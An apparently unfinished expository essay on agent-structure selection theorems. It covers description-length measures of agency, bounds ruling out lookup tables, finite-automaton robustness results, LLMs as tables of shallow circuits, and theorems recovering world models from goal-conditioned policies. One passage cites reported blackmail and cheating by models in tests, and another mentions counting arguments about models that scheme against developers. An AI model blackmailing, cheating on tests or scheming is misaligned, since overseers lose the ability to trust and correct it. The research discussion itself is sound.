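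The threshold *r* can't be too high either. With two actions to choose from, only 2ᵗ sequences of actions are possible in *t* steps of any one environment, so there is a best achievable result. If *r* is higher than that, every policy fails, agents included. Altair therefore replaces *r* with δ, the gap between a policy's performance and ideal performance. Written out, the surviving set is

POL(*t*, δ, *n*) = {π : ideal(*t*) − perf(π, *t*) ≤ δ and len(π) ≤ *n*}

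It isn't obvious whether ideal(*t*) should be the result of a policy that has been told which environment it is in, or the best average result available to a policy that starts without knowing. The second is fairer. In the environment where two buttons swap effects from run to run, the informed policy never presses the wrong button, but any other policy has to start with a guess. Measured against the informed policy, even a perfect learner would begin with an unavoidable gap.

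### A floor under struct(π)

Altair sets struct to 1 for an ideal agent and tentatively to 0 for a lookup table. He presumes that most policies are close to 0, just as most settings of a neural network's weights perform terribly. The aim is to find a function ε such that

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*) for every π in POL(*t*, δ, *n*)

With such a function, someone could calculate the minimum amount of agent structure a machine-learning model must have from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. If ε were 0.3, the model's struct would be at least 0.7. This would be only a lower bound, so it couldn't rule out further agents inside the policy.

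The constant function ε = 1 is always valid, because struct is never negative, but it gives no information about any policy. The smallest valid ε is 1 minus the lowest struct among the survivors, so a single survivor with no agent structure raises it to 1, even if a million agents also survive.

Altair expects the surviving policies to become more agent-like as the required performance rises, the size limit falls and the run gets longer. Tightening the performance or size requirement can only remove policies from the set, so it can't lower the minimum amount of agent structure. Lengthening the run can add policies, because one that was behind after 100 steps may have caught up after 1,000. Altair expects agents to outperform simple heuristics in the long run, but this would have to be proved.

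He would like ε to approach 0 for every *n*, and writes this as a limit in which *t* and δ both go to infinity. The direction of δ must be a slip, probably left over from the version with *r*, since a larger gap lets in worse policies. The sensible reading is

for every *n* ≥ len(agent): ε(*t*, δ, *n*) → 0 as *t* → ∞ and δ → 0

Even in this form, the limit is demanding. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* bits, so struct and the best ε can each take only finitely many values. A quantity with finitely many possible values can approach 0 only by eventually being exactly 0. The limit therefore requires struct to be exactly 1 for every program within the size limit whose gap gets arbitrarily close to 0 at arbitrarily late times. A program that performs perfectly and has a struct of 0.99 would refute it. A provable theorem would probably have to be weaker, for example requiring only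 that ε eventually stays below 0.1.

### How the bound could fail

Altair allows that a whole set of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure. For example, if the environments are mazes without loops, a policy can perform perfectly by following the left wall. The size limit doesn't exclude this rule, which is much shorter than an agent and so fits within any limit that an agent does. Altair therefore requires a diverse class of environments, but nobody has worked out how diverse it has to be.

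The performance measure could also be too easy. If a policy only needs to choose its first few actions correctly to get the maximum score, it could do so by luck or by following a short rule. Wentworth's condition that a system steers far-away parts of the world suggests making performance depend on more and more distant parts of the environment. This would require environments in which distance is defined.

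The limit may also not exist, because its value depends on how *t* and δ change together. Suppose a rule with no agent structure makes one mistake at the start and none afterwards. If performance is the average score per step, with one point for each correct step, the rule's gap is 1/*t*. Setting δ to 2/*t* never excludes the rule, while setting it to 1/(2*t*) always does. If performance is the total score instead, the gap stays at 1 and any δ below 1 excludes the rule. So the choice between average and total score can decide whether the theorem is true. Altair also offers weaker versions that change only one of the two quantities, but with the average score and a fixed δ, the rule isn't excluded once the run is long enough.

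Altair lists some other forms that a theorem might take:

- Policies that do better than average have some agent structure. This seems doubtful unless the environments are demanding, because a wall-follower does far better in mazes than the average program.
- The only policy with optimal performance is the one with agent structure. Without a size limit, program B is a counterexample.
- Policies that perform well end up containing a model of their particular environment. This concerns only one part of an agent, and researchers have proved several results of this kind.
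- Agent structure is formally undecidable, so that no procedure can determine it for every program. A floor could still exist, since mathematicians can prove things about all programs of some kind without having a procedure that tests each one.

Altair thinks a proof could also settle what "agent" should mean. Claude Shannon derived his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, and people took the derivation as a good reason to adopt the measure. If a proof showed that an intuitive standard of robust performance implies one particular structure, it would be a similarly good reason to call that structure an agent.

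### Counting the bits between a policy and an agent

None of this gives a way to calculate struct(π). A commenter on LessWrong proposed one in a discussion of how anyone could prove theorems about structure and not just behaviour. The proposal is to fix one maximally agent-like program, specifically one that maximizes utility, and measure how many bits of instructions it takes to turn that program into the policy under study. Program A can play this role if we assume that it is an ideal agent. A policy that is A with a few changes then needs only short instructions.

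Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs, makes this precise. K(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then halts, and K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given *y* as input. Programs are strings of bits, so K(π | A) is the minimum number of bits needed to turn A into π. The length of any program that turns A into π is an upper bound on K(π | A).

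This number alone is a poor measure of similarity. A program that always outputs 0 may be only 50 bits long, so the short instruction "ignore A and write these 50 bits" produces it, and it would seem very close to an ideal agent. Algorithmic information distance, in its usual form, avoids this problem by taking the larger of K(π | A) and K(A | π). Producing A from the trivial program takes as many bits as writing A from scratch, so the distance between them is large.

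The comment stops at a distance. Dividing by the length of the longer program, after compressing both as far as possible, turns it into a score from 0 to 1, apart from small rounding terms:

struct(π) = 1 − max(K(π | A), K(A | π)) / max(K(π), K(A))

The table below uses invented numbers, on the assumption that A has 10,000 bits and can't be compressed.

| Policy | Bits to turn A into it | Bits to turn it into A | Larger K | Score |
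|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a few changes to its planner | 300 | 200 | 10,100 | 0.97 |
| A's world model, with reflexes in place of its planner and values | 4,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| A program that always outputs 0 | 50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.00 |
| A with a million random bits attached that it never reads | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,010,000 | 0.01 |
| B, the lookup table of A's outputs | 200 | 300 | 10,000 | 0.97 |

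The scores for the first three policies are reasonable, but the other two scores are badly wrong. Attaching random bits doesn't change how A works, yet its score drops almost to 0 because the distance counts every bit of difference, whether or not it matters. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a page of online notes, gives a related objection to using K as a measure of complexity, since K is highest for totally random things. Developers usually start training a neural network from random weights. If much of that randomness remains, the network could contain a complete agent and still get a score close to 0.

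The lookup table B is supposed to have a struct of 0, but the distance can count it as almost the same object as A, the program whose behaviour it records. Short instructions can produce B by running A on every possible history and writing down its outputs. To recover A from B, instructions can try programs in order of length, each with a time limit, until one reproduces the table. If few programs as short as A do so, specifying which of them is A takes only a few more bits. The distance can be this small because it doesn't limit how much computing the instructions may do.

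The filter would remove B for its size before anyone calculated its score, if *n* limits the length of the program as written rather than K. But a measure of structure still shouldn't give a table a score of 0.97. Limiting the instructions' running time might fix this, since no program can write out an exponentially large table quickly, but the score would then also depend on the time limit.

### Why a short policy that acts like an agent might be one

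The commenter is optimistic because of a counting argument. Altair points out that informal arguments of this kind are common in AI safety. People describe a type of model, such as one that schemes against its developers, and argue that such models make up a large or small share of those that pass some selection. He hopes the formalism can make these arguments exact.

The argument for short programs can be set out as follows:

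1. There are 2ᴸ programs of *L* bits, and almost none of them act like A.
2. Some of those that do are A with extra bits that make little or no difference. There are roughly 2 to the power *L* − len(A) of these.
3. Any other design S with the same behaviour also has variants with extra bits, roughly 2 to the power *L* − len(S) of them.
4. So if somebody draws a program at random from those that act like A, the odds that it is a variant of A and not of S are about 2 to the power len(S) − len(A), to 1.

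If S is 20 bits longer than A, the odds are about a million to one in favour of A. The commenter concludes that a policy that acts like A and is only slightly larger is probably A with slight changes, but adds that the argument would need about 200 pages of clarification.

The same arithmetic counts against agents if S is shorter than A. If it is 20 bits shorter, the odds are a million to one that the program is a variant of S. In a later comment, the same person acknowledges a remaining problem, that some unknown structure might be as short as the one we have in mind, or shorter. In mazes without loops, we already know of such a structure, wall-following. If it takes 100 bits and A takes 10,000, then wall-followers outnumber variants of A by 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ to 1 among programs that always reach the exit. The argument from description length can therefore support agent structure only where we have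 some reason to think that no shortcut exists, which depends on the environments.

Longer designs are also a problem if there are enough of them. A design that is 10 bits longer than A is about a thousand times rarer, but a thousand such designs are together about as common as A. If the number of distinct designs doubles with every extra bit, the total share of designs at each length doesn't shrink as length increases. The argument therefore needs a limit on how many other designs there are, as well as on how short they can be.

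It also applies only to policies that are slightly larger than A, which real ones are unlikely to be. When running time doesn't matter, a planner that tries every sequence of actions needs very little code, but a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. The commenter likes that we know exactly how many bits a model occupies on a hard drive, but that many bits leave room for a vast range of other designs. A practical agent also needs code for shortcuts that make it fast enough to use, and each shortcut increases its distance from A.

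Finally, training adjusts the weights of one particular network step by step rather than drawing a program at random from a list, so the argument needs evidence that training favours short designs to roughly the same degree. Even with that evidence, counting would yield a probability, whereas ε has to hold for every survivor. Counting might support a weaker theorem, for example that 99% of the survivors have a struct of at least 0.9. This is closer to Wentworth's "very likely" and is probably a better target, because a few strange programs couldn't make it false.

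### The choice of A, the language and the problem of calculation

There may be many ideal agents. One could list every plan and compare the results, while another works backwards from the outcomes it values. Both could choose the same actions. Suppose each is 10,000 bits long and the distance between them is 6,000 bits. A policy identical to the backward planner scores 1 if the observer chose that planner as A, and 0.4 if the observer chose the other.

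Such disagreements are at least limited. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a LessWrong post that uses the same mathematics, describes the usual way to prove things about K, which is to assume that a program of a certain length exists and build another from it. Here, one program turns the first ideal agent into the second, and another turns the second into the policy. Running them in sequence turns the first ideal agent into the policy, so the two distances can differ by little more than the distance between the ideal agents. An observer could also take the highest score over a list of acceptable agents, but writing that list requires first deciding which structures count as agents, which is much of what struct was meant to settle.

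All these lengths depend on the programming language, though switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translating program. Two LessWrong users argue about how reassuring this is on the page *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*. One objects that the fixed limit still allows wildly different probabilities, and dxu replies that this is either misleading or false. For struct, it depends on which quantity we care about. If translation adds up to 500 bits in each direction and A's length is 10,000 bits, the score changes by about a tenth at most. But the objection is right about the odds in the counting argument, because every bit doubles or halves them, so 500 bits can turn overwhelming odds for A into overwhelming odds against it.

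No program can calculate K for every string, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose K is above a million bits. That string would have a description far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can still prove that a policy is *at most* a certain distance from A by finding instructions that turn each into the other. A minimum for struct needs this kind of upper bound. The division is harder because it requires proof that K(π) or K(A) is at least a certain size, which finding a good compression can't provide.

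The commenter suggests that anyone troubled by these issues could use a more limited language, such as one without open-ended loops. Every program in that language halts, so an exhaustive search would eventually find the shortest instructions. The search would still be impractical for anything as large as a neural network. An agent that is short in a general-purpose language might also be much longer in the limited one.

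## Ruling out lookup tables

Altair limited a policy's description length so that lookup tables would fail his filter, but he didn't calculate how tight the limit has to be. Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), written during a fellowship that Altair ran, calculates this for any program that takes in strings and returns strings.

Observations alone can't exclude a table. Suppose a sealed box has returned *x* + 1 for every number *x* tried so far. It could contain a list of those inputs and their answers, and more tests would only require a longer list. But a program that adds 1 stays the same length however many inputs we test, while a table needs a row for each input it answers. Someone who knows the length of the program in the box can therefore rule out a table if the box correctly answers more inputs than a table of that length could hold.

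### The shortest possible table

Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input-output pair and searches the list for the input it receives. For a hundred inputs of a billion bits each, writing out every pair in full takes at least 200 billion bits. A table can be much shorter if it stores a short codeword for each string and uses a separate program to translate them, so a lower bound on the table's length has to hold for the best possible code.

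Let the table have *M* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let the *i*-th distinct entry occur *cᵢ* times. If its codeword is *lᵢ* bits long, the table takes up Σ *cᵢlᵢ* bits. The codewords can't all be short, because the program must be able to tell where each one ends. Every code that allows this satisfies the Kraft-McMillan inequality:

Σ 2^(−*lᵢ*) ≤ 1

A one-bit codeword uses up half of this allowance, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on. The shortest table uses all of it, since otherwise some codeword could be shorter. Minimising the table's length under this constraint, with Lagrange multipliers, makes each *cᵢ* proportional to 2^(−*lᵢ*). The *cᵢ* add up to *M* and the powers of 2 add up to 1, so *cᵢ* = *M* · 2^(−*lᵢ*), which means that *lᵢ* = log₂(*M*/*cᵢ*). The shortest table therefore has

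L_min = Σ *cᵢ* log₂(*M*/*cᵢ*) bits

Real tables are longer, because codewords have a whole number of bits and the program also needs code for searching and translating.

With *k* input-output pairs and no repeated entries, *M* is 2*k*, every *cᵢ* is 1, and the bound is 2*k* · log₂(2*k*). For 501 pairs this is 9,989 bits, and for 502 it is 10,011. So if a 10,000-bit program answers 502 such inputs correctly, it isn't a lookup table in Harwood's sense. In Harwood's example, a million-bit program seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of its input, and about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. The program might still compute some other function that agrees with the expected one on every input tested.

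Policies are harder to test because they repeat the same few actions. Harwood recommends choosing inputs with varied outputs, but a policy with two actions allows little variety. If it takes each action half the time, the bound falls to *k* · log₂(2*k*) + 2*k*, which passes 10,000 bits only after 792 correct answers.

The bound also assumes that the table stores its inputs, which is unnecessary if each row's position shows which input it belongs to. Suppose the inputs are the 8,192 possible histories of 13 bits. A program can store 8,192 one-bit actions in order and use the history as the position to look up. It fits within 10,000 bits and answers every input, and most people would call it a lookup table. For a policy with two actions, a safer rule is to require more correct answers than the program has bits, which excludes every table that uses at least one bit per answer.

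### Where a table ends and a calculation begins

A commenter under Harwood's post found the distinction somewhat arbitrary, since programs range from pure tables to direct calculation. One program might divide its input by *N* and look up the remainder in a table of *N* rows. Another might contain a method for checking an answer but none for finding one, so it tries every possible answer until one passes.

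Harwood accepts that some programs are hybrids of a table and a computation. He says that each input has its own row in a pure table, whereas many inputs share a row in the remainder program. The part that works out the remainder captures something about the function. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a whole number can use a table of ten rows and still give the right answer for every whole number, and Harwood would count it as computing the function.

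His reply about the program that guesses and checks is less convincing. He says the program must already have calculated an answer to check it, but the commenter correctly explained that it needn't. A program can confirm that 43 is the square root of 1,849 by multiplying 43 by itself, without any method for finding roots. The guess-and-check program matters here because it is closer to a planner than a table or a formula is, since a planner also generates candidates and tests them.

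Another reader asked about a program that applies a hash function before looking up its answer in a table. The function assigns every possible input to one of a fixed number of rows, so the program has an answer for every input. The reader suggested counting distinct outputs instead of inputs, and Harwood agreed that this count limits any attempt to exclude tables used anywhere in a program. With two actions, the count is two, so the test excludes almost nothing.

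One commenter challenged the whole exercise, arguing that for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood answered that if there are more possible inputs than the program can store, a table must give a wrong output for some input that a calculation gets right, even if the two agree on everything tested so far. The commenter accepted this but maintained that *which* algorithm a box contains almost always matters more than whether it is a table. This seems right for agent structure, since the wall-following rule for mazes is neither a table nor an agent. Harwood calls his result a "(very weak!)" selection theorem.

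### Tables that run out of rows

*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, by Winter Cross, also relies on the fact that a finite table eventually runs out of entries. Cross assumes only that the policy is a deterministic finite automaton, and doesn't need to know its length. Such an automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state according to each symbol. The string encodes the history so far, the goal and the environment's starting state. Each state of the automaton has an action attached, and the policy takes the action of the state the automaton is in when the string ends.

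The environments, which Cross adapts from the General Agents framework, form a sequence in which each is finite and contains the one before it. The policy can never move from the older part of an environment into the newly added part. Performance in an environment is the sum of the policy's chances of success over every combination of goal and starting state, so it never falls as the environments grow. Cross defines robustness as the rate at which performance grows along the sequence, ignoring constant factors. Performance in any single environment can't serve as the measure, because a finite table can always get arbitrarily close to the best possible score.

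To make a table into a policy, Cross adds a default action for every input that isn't listed. The rows of a finite table mention only some finite number *C* of combinations of goal and starting state. In a run with any other combination, the policy never meets an input from its table, because the goal and starting state are part of every input and don't change. It takes its default action throughout. So in the *j*-th environment,

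perf(table, *j*) ≤ *C* + perf(always take the default action, *j*)

Since *C* is fixed, the table's performance grows no faster in the long run than that of its default action.

A small example shows how an automaton can do better. Suppose the *j*-th environment has *j* separate rooms, numbered from 1. The policy starts in one of them and opens the door by pressing left and then right. A wrong press ends the run. The input is the room number in binary, followed by 0 if the policy has pressed nothing and 1 if it has pressed left. The automaton has two states, L ("press left") and R ("press right"), and starts in L. From either state, reading 0 takes it to L and reading 1 takes it to R.

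In room 5 (101 in binary), the first input is 1010. The automaton passes through R, L, R and L, and presses left. The next input, 1011, takes it through R, L, R and R, so it presses right and the door opens. The same thing happens in every room.

| Policy | Doors opened out of 10 | Out of 100 | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left, or always press right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table for the first 100 rooms | 10 | 100 | 100 |
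| Two-state automaton | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Because a policy that is more robust than every default action can't be a table, Cross reasons that it must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. (If it took only one action on infinitely many inputs, a table could list the finitely many exceptions and use that action as the default.) An automaton with a fixed number of states must revisit a state when it reads a long enough string, so any action it takes on infinitely many inputs must be reachable through a loop. Cross concludes that the automaton contains at least two distinct loops, leading to different actions. In the example, these are L's loop back to itself on 0 and R's loop back to itself on 1.

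This conclusion is slightly too strong, because two actions can share one loop. Suppose we encode room *r* as a string of 2*r* ones before the first press and 2*r* + 1 ones after it. An automaton that starts in L and switches state at every symbol opens every door, and its only loop runs from L to R and back. The proof does show that each of two actions can follow arbitrarily many trips round some loop, whereas in a table's automaton only the default action can.

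Ignoring constant factors also makes the theorem miss some easy cases. If each door needed just one press, left in half the rooms and right in the others, a perfect policy would open twice as many doors as one that always pressed left. Both totals grow in proportion to *j*, so the two policies count as equally robust. The perfect policy's lead over every default action still grows without limit, so the inequality above shows that it can't be a table.

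Nobody can observe a growth rate over infinitely many environments. A policy that opens every door in the first thousand rooms may be a table with rows for only those rooms. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the original problem that finite observations can't rule out a lookup table.

Cross thinks the loops show that a robust policy exploits some pattern in its inputs, but that this points only "vaguely" towards agent structure. The two-state automaton, for example, opens every door without predicting anything or representing a goal. Cross reports a similar result for pushdown automata, which add a stack for memory, and hopes that stronger assumptions about the environments could imply that a policy contains something like a world model or a search process.

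### Capable systems that may work like tables

Some trained systems perform well and seem to work much like tables. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a type of neural network that controls a robot by gradually turning random noise into a sequence of movements, guided by camera images. They trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place, and then put the cup between those places. The network almost exactly repeated one of the demonstrations, whereas one that generalised would have blended the nearby movements. It also replayed a demonstration when shown pictures of a cat and a dog.

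They then built an explicit table, which converts the camera images into a short code and replays the demonstration with the closest code. On fairly small datasets, it matched the original network's performance while using 0.34% of the computing time and less than 1% of the memory. Such networks typically have over 100 million parameters, enough to store 30 demonstrations, so a size limit couldn't have ruled out memorisation in the original. The explicit table isn't a pure table in Harwood's sense, because its trained encoder, like the hash function in the reader's question, determines which new images count as similar to old ones.

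Researchers disagree about whether large language models are also like tables. The unfinished note *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Its author expects a typical model to be far better at chess than at "chmess", which is chess with altered rules. On this theory, a model can still do a rare task if the task splits into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and naming the capital of Bolivia. This is a theory of behaviour, and it is hard to refute unless someone measures similarity before the test, because almost any success can be explained afterwards as a combination of familiar tasks.

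*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, proposes that a network holds a vast number of small circuits, overlapping in the same weights and each taking few steps in sequence, and that a quick parallel process selects which ones to use. The author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as the models of early 2026 would be ruthless optimisers, but thought they weren't, and offers this structure as the explanation. The author's evidence is that models seemed to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure, and that their blackmail and cheating in tests looked opportunistic. These are impressions of particular models at the time, and a bad planner could have given the same impressions.

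If the theory were true, developers might make a model safe by finding its bad circuits and removing them. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters has fewer than a quadrillion circuits. The number of independent circuits must be far lower, because a trillion 16-bit parameters hold only 16 trillion bits, or 0.016 bits for each of a quadrillion circuits. The author also doubts that enough circuits would fit, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. As with Harwood's tables, a limited number of circuits can cover so many histories only if each circuit handles a great many, and then the circuits must be doing real computation.

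Several commenters accepted much of this description but not the conclusions. One pointed out that a logic gate is also a shallow circuit, and that gates can be combined into any program. This is a strong objection, because a planner such as program A could be built entirely from gates, none of which plans. Checking circuits one by one might therefore not reveal what they do together.

Another disagreement was over how much information a model can carry forward as it reasons. The author suspected that general-purpose search would be difficult because each token, a word or piece of a word, passes on only about ten bits. David Mannheim replied that people also have limited short-term memory and mostly rely on shallow heuristics. Others pointed out that far more than ten bits gets through, because a model processing a new token can also read internal states that it computed in lower layers at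 earlier tokens. But information moves up a layer each time it is passed on this way, so with only about a hundred layers, it can be passed on only about a hundred times.

A model can avoid that limit by writing out its reasoning as text and reading it back. The author concedes that long chains of such text might make the whole theory moot. He or she leans towards agents over "stochastic parrots" (systems that merely recombine what they have read) by 55% to 45%. One commenter suspected that models also generalise more deeply, through a rich world model encoded in relatively few circuits, but allowed that a world model could equally be spread across many shallow circuits. In that case, even a giant table of circuits could contain a world model, which is one of the three parts of an agent.

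## What good performance proves about a world model

Researchers have proved more about the world model than about the other two parts that an agent is supposed to have. The oldest result is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that their parts correspond. They called a regulator successful if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, it could make outcomes more predictable by always bringing about whichever is more common overall. A successful regulator therefore produces one outcome per state, and the simplest way to do this is to take one action per state. Conant and Ashby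 called such a rule a model of the system, but a regulator that takes the same action in every state also follows such a rule. A commenter on the Alignment Forum imagined a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with garbage, which counts as good because the outcome is very predictable. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise objects that this definition of an internal model is far too permissive.

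Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a more informative theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Suppose a policy still does nearly as well as possible after any of a large enough set of changes to how the environment works. One such change is altering the distribution of a hidden variable. An observer can then work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the policy's actions. The model is exact if the policy is optimal.

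### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their environment is a controlled Markov process, which has a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. These probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The policy sees the full current state and receives a goal as part of its input, so there is no reward.

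The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these that the policy must complete in order, and its depth *n* is the length of the list. A composite goal is a set of such lists, and the policy can achieve it by completing any one of them. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

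A policy is δ-optimal up to depth *n* if, for every goal of at most that depth,

P(the policy achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible policy achieves it)

If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this policy must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the policy computes its actions or how it was trained.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities. The world model of Altair's ideal agent is different, because that agent starts without knowing which world it is in and learns from observations. A δ-optimal policy must be competent in its one environment from the first step, so any learning happened earlier.

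### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an observer wants to find *p*, the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*. The observer gives the policy a composite goal with two branches. Both require it to take action *a* in *s* *N* times, returning to *s* between attempts. The first branch requires at most *k* of these attempts to lead to *s′*, and the second requires more than *k*. The branches begin with different actions, so the policy's first action reveals which one it has chosen.

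The policy can't influence how many of the *N* tries succeed, so it does best by choosing the more likely branch. When *k* is small, that is "more than *k*". As the observer raises *k*, the policy eventually switches to "at most *k*". A perfect policy switches at the median number of successes, which is within 1 of *Np*, so dividing the switching point by *N* gives an estimate of *p*.

This table shows the choices open to a policy around the switching point when *p* is 0.3 and *N* is 50.

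| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Choice if δ = 0.1 | Choice if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.67 | More than *k* | More than *k* |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 | More than *k* | Either |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 | At most *k* | Either |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.32 | At most *k* | At most *k* |

When δ is 0.1, the policy must switch at 15, which gives exactly the right estimate, 15/50 = 0.3. When δ is 0.5, the policy may choose any branch that is at least half as likely as the other. It can then switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate is between 0.28 and 0.32.

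To get a guarantee for every *p*, Richens and colleagues first show that the chance of at least as many successes as the switching point, and the chance of at most as many, must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). They then use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, to show that the switching point is within √(*Np*(1 − *p*)/(1 − δ)) of *Np*. Dividing by *N* and writing the result in terms of depth gives

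|estimate − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the depth of the goal, not the number of tries. Each try adds two items to the list, taking the action and getting the required result, and the opening move adds one more, so *N* tries give *n* = 2*N* + 1. For fifty tries, *n* = 101. With *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is then √(0.42/90) ≈ 0.068, which is much looser than the values in the table because it covers the worst case.

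The bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, for any δ below 1. If δ is 0.9, the policy need only succeed a tenth as often as the best one, and goals of depth 901 give the same bound of 0.068. A policy that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model, if it meets this standard on very long goals.

Good performance can prove very little about rare events. With *p* = 0.001, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.0047, more than four times *p*, so the policy may contain almost no information about that transition. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from a policy that is optimal only for goals it must meet at the very next step. Such a policy only has to pick the action most likely to work, and the same action can be the best one whether it works 90% of the time or 20%.

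They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training policies on increasingly long records of random behaviour. At every depth, the trained policies failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the goal depth *n* that the policies could achieve increased. The environment was tiny, but the result is encouraging because real policies are much more likely to be good on average than good at everything.

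The model recovered in this way contains less information than the causal model of Richens and Everitt. For example, if a switch and a lamp always change in the same step, the transition probabilities don't show which one causes the other to change. A policy can achieve any goal in this environment without that knowledge, but would need it if someone later disconnected the lamp. Coping with new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

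### Random policies and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the policy never acts at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), a paper from Dovetail, removes both assumptions.

If a policy may randomise, the observer looks for the point where "at most *k*" becomes its more probable choice. This works only if δ is below ½. A policy that tosses a coin between the two branches succeeds half the time whatever *k* is, which is always at least half as good as the best policy, and its choices reveal nothing. For smaller δ, Cifuentes proves that

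|estimate − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L*/*N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*, where *L* = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For 50 tries, *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.113, compared with 0.068 for a policy that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes finds the weaker bound reasonable because randomised methods often require less understanding of a problem. For instance, the usual randomised test for whether a number is prime relies on simpler mathematics than the efficient test that uses no randomness.

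The same bound holds when the policy gets only partial observations, even if every state looks identical to it. Cifuentes explains that, for the goals in the proof, moving at random after the first step is optimal. A random walk in such an environment keeps returning to *s* and taking action *a* there, and there is no penalty for being slow. Only the first decision matters, and to make it well the policy needs to judge which branch is likelier.

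The result also depends on defining goals in terms of the true states, so a policy can achieve a goal without any sign that it has. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an optimal policy would not need any information about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if speed counted.

Another of Cifuentes's results uses much simpler goals. The branch "at most 15 successes in 50 tries" is a huge collection of lists, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes instead has the policy choose between just two lists, *r* successes in a row or *m* failures in a row, which have probabilities *pʳ* and (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. If *p* is 0.3, a perfect policy prefers three failures in a row (0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). Those two choices alone show that *p* is between about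 0.276 and 0.318.

With goals of depth proportional to *n*, the error is of order log *n*/*n*. This shrinks faster than the original bound's 1/√*n* for policies that make mistakes, but is no improvement for perfect policies, since the median method already has an error of order 1/*n*. The main advantage is that the policy has to be good at far fewer goals, so the theorem applies to more policies.

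### Encoding a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the policy uses it for planning or anything else. Programs A (the planner), B (the table of its outputs) and C (the table with an idle planner beside it) illustrate the difference. If all three accept goals as part of their input and A is δ-optimal, B and C make the same first moves as A for every goal. The observer therefore recovers the same transition probabilities from each. The information is in B because A needed it to compute B's rows, but B never uses it to predict anything.

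Cifuentes's observation about random movement allows an even simpler example. For each transition, a program could store the value of *k* at which to switch, such as 15 out of 50. Given one of the goals from the proof, it compares the goal's *k* with the stored value, makes the corresponding first move, and then moves at random. It would do perfectly on those goals. The stored values are a rough list of transition probabilities, so the program contains a world model and uses it to choose a branch, but it never uses the model to predict where its own actions will lead. A program that did well on *every* goal up to depth *n* would need much more skill, but the proof doesn't use any of it.

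One LessWrong user has objected on similar grounds to a family of theorems that includes coherence theorems, the good regulator theorem and the result of Richens and Everitt. In each case, an observer constructs a utility function or a model that fits the policy's behaviour, but the theorem doesn't show that the policy uses anything like it to compute its actions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong post that extends Conant and Ashby's result, also concedes that the theorem alone doesn't establish anything about structure. The user argues that these theorems treat a policy as a single node in a diagram, with inputs and outputs but no internal parts. A proof about structure would have to start by assuming that the policy has some.

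This diagnosis seems right, but relying only on a policy's responses also has a practical advantage, because an observer can learn what the policy must know without learning how it works. As Richens and colleagues point out, their method works when nobody has access to the policy's internals.

### Forcing a model through a bottleneck

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives the regulator an internal structure by splitting it into two stages. Its result is known as the "gooder regulator" theorem. The first stage receives some data *X* and stores a summary *M*. The second stage receives *M* and some new data *Y*, then acts. It has no other access to *X*, so *X* can affect the action only through *M*.

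The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the decisions with the highest expected utility.
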